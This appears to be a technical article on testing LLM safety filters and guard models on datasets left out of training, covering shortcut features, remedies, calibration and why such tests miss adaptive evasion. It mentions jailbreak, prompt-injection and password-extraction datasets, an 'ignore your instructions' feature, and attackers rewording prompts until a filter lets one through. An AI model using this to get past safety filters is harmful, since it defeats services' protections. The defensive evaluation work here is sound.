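*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) ran this test on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them unsafe. The unsafe prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. Two password datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf, use the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 to test. Six contain only unsafe prompts, five only safe ones, and six a mix of both.

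The filters were linear probes on four language models. Each probe was a logistic regression on the model's activation vector at the last token of the user's message. Fomin compared the leave-one-dataset-out test with five-fold cross-validation, which splits all the data into five random parts and tests on each part after training on the other four.

The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the share of unsafe items caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one.

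| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, datasets left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded figures in the last row differ by 16.9, but Fomin gives the gap as 16.5.) The Llama probe ranked the safe prompt above the unsafe one in 0.4% of pairs under cross-validation and in 8.8% when the prompts came from datasets left out of training.

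The AUC of 0.996 proves little, because a filter could score almost as high on this benchmark by recognising only the source of each prompt. If it scored each prompt by the share of unsafe prompts in that source, it would label about 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUC of 0.974, based on the source sizes and unsafe shares that Fomin lists.

Six of the datasets have official test splits, which allow a comparison of accuracy on each. These figures are for the Llama probe.

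| Dataset | Ordinary test | Dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (mixed injections and jailbreaks) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (safe emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

On jayavibhav, the error rate rose from 5.5% to 30.9%. The gap on deepset could be due to chance, because its official test split has only 116 prompts. The two columns also use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

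The false-alarm rate on Enron rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when Enron was left out of training, and dataset shortcuts are a plausible reason. The obvious sources of email left in the training data are LLMail and BIPIA, two datasets of injection attacks in which nearly every item is unsafe, so a probe trained on them could learn to classify emails as unsafe. Fomin didn't test this explanation directly.

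Datasets with only one label make shortcuts easiest, but they explain only part of the gap. On five of the mixed datasets, the average gap in accuracy was 12.5 points. Fomin left BIPIA out of that average because 95% of its items are unsafe. Including it raises the average to 41.1 points.

Results also varied within a single type of attack. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A good result on one left-out dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe will do on another.

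Some of the fall in AUC may come from pooling the scores. The five probes in cross-validation are almost identical, but each left-out dataset gets its scores from a probe trained on a different mix of data. If one probe scores everything higher than another, pooling their scores lowers the AUC even if each ranks its own dataset well. Pooling doesn't affect the accuracy gaps on single datasets, which are large enough to support Fomin's conclusion on their own.

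Fomin tested only classifiers on top of frozen language models, so the gap may differ in size for a guard model whose own weights are trained. A more flexible classifier isn't necessarily better, though. A two-layer neural network on the same Llama activations had an AUC of 0.841 on left-out datasets, compared with 0.912 for logistic regression.

### Predicting the source dataset

A simple way to look for shortcuts is to train a classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin did this with features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that converts an activation vector into a long list of features, most of them zero, where each feature ideally stands for one concept. The classifier identified the right dataset for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. With the ordinary activations instead of these features, accuracy was 89.1%.

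A high figure shows that the filter could use a shortcut, but not that it does. Emails and trivia questions differ in many legitimate ways, so any good representation of text will separate them. A low figure would be more informative, because a filter can't exploit differences between sources that its features don't capture.

### The coefficient-retention score

Fomin's other diagnostic looks at what the filter learned. A linear probe has a coefficient $w_j$ for each feature $j$. Let $w_j^{(-i)}$ be that coefficient when dataset $i$ is left out of training. The retention score is the lowest ratio over all the datasets:

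$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose there are three datasets and two features:

| Feature | Coefficient, all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore your instructions" | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| Email header | −2.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −0.3 | 0.15 |

The coefficient for the "ignore your instructions" feature hardly depends on any one dataset. The email header feature counts as evidence of safety almost entirely because of dataset C. Fomin classifies a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

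Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients in the Llama probe, 14 (28%) were shortcuts by this rule. For Gemma, the share was 44%. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as likely to be active on unsafe prompts as on safe ones, so a developer who checked only whether a feature correlates with harm would have accepted them.

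A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. Mosscap, with Gandalf merged into it, is the benchmark's only source of password-extraction attacks, so leaving it out should lower the coefficients even of features that legitimately detect those attacks. Mosscap accounts for more of the Llama shortcuts than any other dataset. When several features carry the same information, the coefficient of one can also shrink because the classifier relies more on the others, with little effect on the verdicts. Retention also depends on which other datasets are in the benchmark. In the example above, a second source of safe emails could keep the email header's coefficient from collapsing when C is left out, and the feature would then pass as stable while still being a shortcut.

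### What removing the shortcuts changed

Removing the 14 features barely changed average performance on left-out datasets, though it should have helped if those features caused the gap. The average AUC over the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866, with deepset improving by 2.8 points and jayavibhav getting worse by 2.4. Fomin concludes that other features carry the same information, and doesn't claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

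Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table shows how much each changed accuracy on left-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Training against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting items by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
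| Weighting by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Giving each type of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing safe and unsafe items | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these methods comes close to eliminating the accuracy gaps of 15 to 25 points on the worst datasets. The row on balancing is not very informative, because the original probe already weighted the two classes equally. The settings weren't tuned exhaustively, so a better-tuned version of one of these methods might help more.

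The most informative result comes from removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the dataset directions must also carry information about harm. Removing the dataset directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. In this representation, some of the features that identify an email attack dataset also identify an attack, so deleting them removes information about attacks too.

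These experiments don't show how much of the gap comes from shortcuts. A left-out dataset may contain attacks unlike the others, or its makers may have defined unsafe differently. Either would lower accuracy even for a filter that had learned no shortcuts. All seven remedies reused the same data. A developer could instead add safe emails to match the email attacks, and harmful requests in the style of the safe question sets, so that the format no longer predicts the label. Fomin didn't test this.

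### Leaving out a whole type of attack

When HarmBench is left out, AdvBench stays in training, and both consist of direct harmful requests. Leaving out every dataset of one type is a harder test. Fomin compared the two on the Llama probe:

| Type left out | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole type left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
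| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Safe prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The large drop for harmful requests suggests that the probe needs some examples of them in training to catch others. For jailbreaks and injections, training on related datasets barely helped. The probe's result on LLMail improved by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were also left out.

A service that expects new kinds of misuse should run both tests. Leaving out one dataset tests the filter on familiar misuse from an unfamiliar source, while leaving out a type of misuse tests it on misuse that nobody had thought to include. Formats and rules can be left out in the same way. Of the three unfamiliar benchmarks that Pham and colleagues used to measure calibration, one had a new format of agent log and two had policies that the filter hadn't trained on.

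### A fixed set of unfamiliar datasets

Researchers can use less compute by training the filter once and testing it on a fixed group of datasets kept out of training. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, which compared 15 defences. They trained four filters on 18 datasets, then tested them on held-out items from those datasets and on nine other datasets. They removed duplicates within and between datasets. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their published precision, recall and sample sizes.

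| Filter | AUC, familiar → new | Unsafe prompts caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on single words | 0.990 → 0.951 | 61.8% → 39.6% | 0.06% → 0.02% |
| BERT | 0.994 → 0.945 | 91.7% → 74.7% | 0.5% → 3.1% |
| DeBERTa | 0.996 → 0.976 | 96.3% → 91.0% | 0.4% → 2.9% |
| GPT-2 | 0.994 → 0.969 | 85.9% → 75.5% | 0.3% → 1.2% |

DeBERTa's AUC fell by only 2 points, but its false-alarm rate rose about sevenfold. A service that had set its threshold on the datasets used in training would have noticed the extra false alarms much more than the drop in AUC.

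Accuracy is misleading in this comparison. The random forest caught far fewer unsafe prompts on the new datasets, yet its accuracy rose from 93.8% to 97.9% because unsafe prompts made up only 3.5% of the new test set, compared with 16% of the familiar one. F1 also depends on the share of unsafe prompts, but that explains only a small part of DeBERTa's drop from 0.97 to 0.67. With its original error rates, DeBERTa would still have had an F1 of about 0.93 on the new mix.

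The drops in AUC are smaller than Fomin's. One likely reason is that two of the new datasets are role-play jailbreaks, and the training data already included jailbreaks collected from the internet. The new test also has only 376 unsafe prompts. When the group of held-out datasets is fixed, the result depends heavily on which ones the tester held out. Rotating through all the datasets shows how much the result varies.

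### Testing on later data

A service can also train a filter on its traffic up to some date and test it on later traffic. This matches how the filter will be used, since it will always classify messages written after its training. If the training and test data both come from the service's own users, dataset shortcuts also matter less because the sources stay the same.

The weakness of testing on later data is that messages may change little in a few weeks. A filter trained on messages up to June can do well in July because the same users send the same kinds of request, then fail when the service opens in a new country or adds a feature. Copies of old prompts also keep circulating, so the tester should search the later data for near-duplicates of training items and report results with and without them. As in an audit, the miss rate is harder to measure than the false-alarm rate.

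A test by date works best alongside a leave-one-dataset-out test. If a filter does well on later traffic but badly on left-out datasets, it probably suits the service's current traffic and will need close monitoring when that traffic changes.

### Choosing the datasets

The left-out datasets should differ from the training data in the ways that the service's future traffic might, such as format, language, length and type of misuse. Fomin recommends choosing sources that cover distinct kinds of attack and format, and using the source-prediction classifier as a check. If two datasets were built the same way, training on one will make the other look too easy.

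Public collections can supply sources for these tests, but the sources need sorting. *SoK* (2025) describes JailbreakDB, which contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and about 1.1 million benign prompts from 14, with a column that names each prompt's source. A source can be a dataset, a collection of other datasets or an attack method, so a developer should group related sources before leaving any out. The jailbreak and benign prompts also have separate lists of sources, which makes it easy for a classifier to learn shortcuts, such as judging a prompt by its source instead of its content.

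At least some datasets should contain both safe and unsafe items in the same format, so that a classifier can't label them all correctly just by recognising their source. Very uniform datasets are less useful. To test the jailbreak detector PromptGuard outside its training distribution, *LlamaFirewall* (2025) combines several datasets because single ones often lacked diversity.

Duplicates between datasets should be removed before the test. In Fomin's benchmark, 10.5% of prompts had an exact copy in another dataset, and all of these were in datasets that contain only safe prompts. When one of these datasets is left out, copies of some of its prompts remain in training, so the false-alarm rate measured on it is probably a little too low.

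### The cost for a guard model

The test needs one training run per dataset. Fomin's logistic regressions took minutes each, but a guard model that takes five hours to fine-tune would need 85 hours for 17 datasets. Sorting the datasets into five groups and leaving out one group at a time cuts this to 25 hours and makes the test somewhat harder. Capping the size of each dataset or using a smaller model from the same family also shortens each run.

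*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) shows that the full procedure is feasible with fine-tuned language models. They used LoRA to train models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, leaving out each of 13 datasets in turn. Doing this for every pairing of three models and three guards took 117 training runs. They kept each run small by using at most 6,000 items per dataset.

The test is most useful when the training data changes or when a developer is choosing between training methods. It doesn't have to be run after every small change. If the results guide the developer's choices, the left-out datasets have in effect become validation data, and the final test needs data from a source not used before.

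### ECE and false alarms on each left-out dataset

A filter's calibration can fail on a new source even if its ranking holds up, so each left-out dataset should have its own calibration figures. Suppose a filter scores a left-out dataset of 200 unsafe and 300 safe items, using a recalibration and a threshold of 0.5 fixed on the other datasets:

| Unsafe probability | Items | Mean score | Unsafe items | Observed share | Gap |
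|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 200 | 0.05 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 50 | 0.35 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.65 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Weighting each gap by its share of the items gives

$$\text{ECE} = 0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.19.$$

The filter flags the 250 items in the bottom two rows. Of the 300 safe items, 100 are flagged, so the false-alarm rate is 33%. The filter passes 50 of the 200 unsafe items, a miss rate of 25%. This version of ECE uses the predicted probability that an item is unsafe instead of the confidence, so it shows that the high scores are too high and the lowest ones are too low.

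ECE is of little use for judging calibration on a dataset with only one label, as the results on all-harmful benchmarks showed. For such a dataset, it is enough to report the mean score, along with the false-alarm rate if every example is safe or the miss rate if every example is unsafe. A developer who wants an ECE can leave a safe dataset and an unsafe one of similar format out of training together and compute it on the pair. The report should list every dataset's figures, because a filter can fail on one dataset and still have a good average.

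Fomin didn't compute ECE, but the false-alarm rates and thresholds give some idea of calibration. At a threshold of 0.5, false alarms on the five all-safe datasets ranged from 0.4% on Dolly to 17.4% on Enron. The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav. Flagging one more item raises F1 only if its probability of being unsafe is more than half the current F1, so a calibrated filter's best threshold can't be above 0.5. The probe's scores therefore appear too high on jayavibhav. On BIPIA, flagging everything would already give an F1 of 0.98, so a calibrated filter's best threshold would be just below 0.5. The probe's best threshold of 0.01 suggests that its scores there are far too low.

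Faulkner and colleagues did compute ECE on each left-out dataset, but for a different quantity, the probability that a guard's verdict is correct. Their models estimate this probability for services whose privacy rules forbid people to read users' messages. Using 10 bins per dataset and averaging over the 13 datasets, they found the lowest average ECE, 0.206, for a model based on Phi-4 that judged the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard. The same model had an AUC of 0.78 at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones, so its scores could still help to choose which verdicts to review, but they advise against reading the scores as estimates of accuracy. They also describe fitting temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the other datasets, but report ECE only for the raw scores, so it's unclear how well those corrections worked on the left-out dataset.

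Lek and colleagues give the closest figures to this kind of test for guard models' own scores. They didn't rotate which datasets were left out of training, and some of the guards' developers haven't disclosed their training data, so some guards may have been trained on these benchmarks. The ECE columns cover the six benchmarks that mix harmful and harmless examples, and the last column covers PHTest, which has only harmless ones.

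| Guard | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE | False alarms on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.025 | 0.266 | 5.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.032 | 0.269 | 19.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.021 | 0.206 | 23.0% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.019 | 0.160 | 12.1% |

Each of the four guards had a low expected calibration error (ECE) on at least one benchmark, but its highest ECE was 8 to 11 times its lowest. A developer could make any of them look well calibrated by reporting only a benchmark on which its ECE was low.

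### Why the test doesn't measure resistance to evasion

A left-out dataset contains attacks written without this filter in mind, whereas a real attacker can send a prompt, see that the service blocked it and try another version. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 64%. The label flip rate rises with the number of rewordings for the same reason. Attackers who learn from each refusal should succeed more often than independent attempts would.

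Fomin makes the same distinction and cites work from 2025 in which attacks tailored to their targets got past twelve published defences. A small gap on left-out datasets means the filter handles unfamiliar sources about as well as familiar ones. To measure resistance to evasion, people or programs must search for failures of the specific filter, with a fixed limit on attempts, and record how many they needed.
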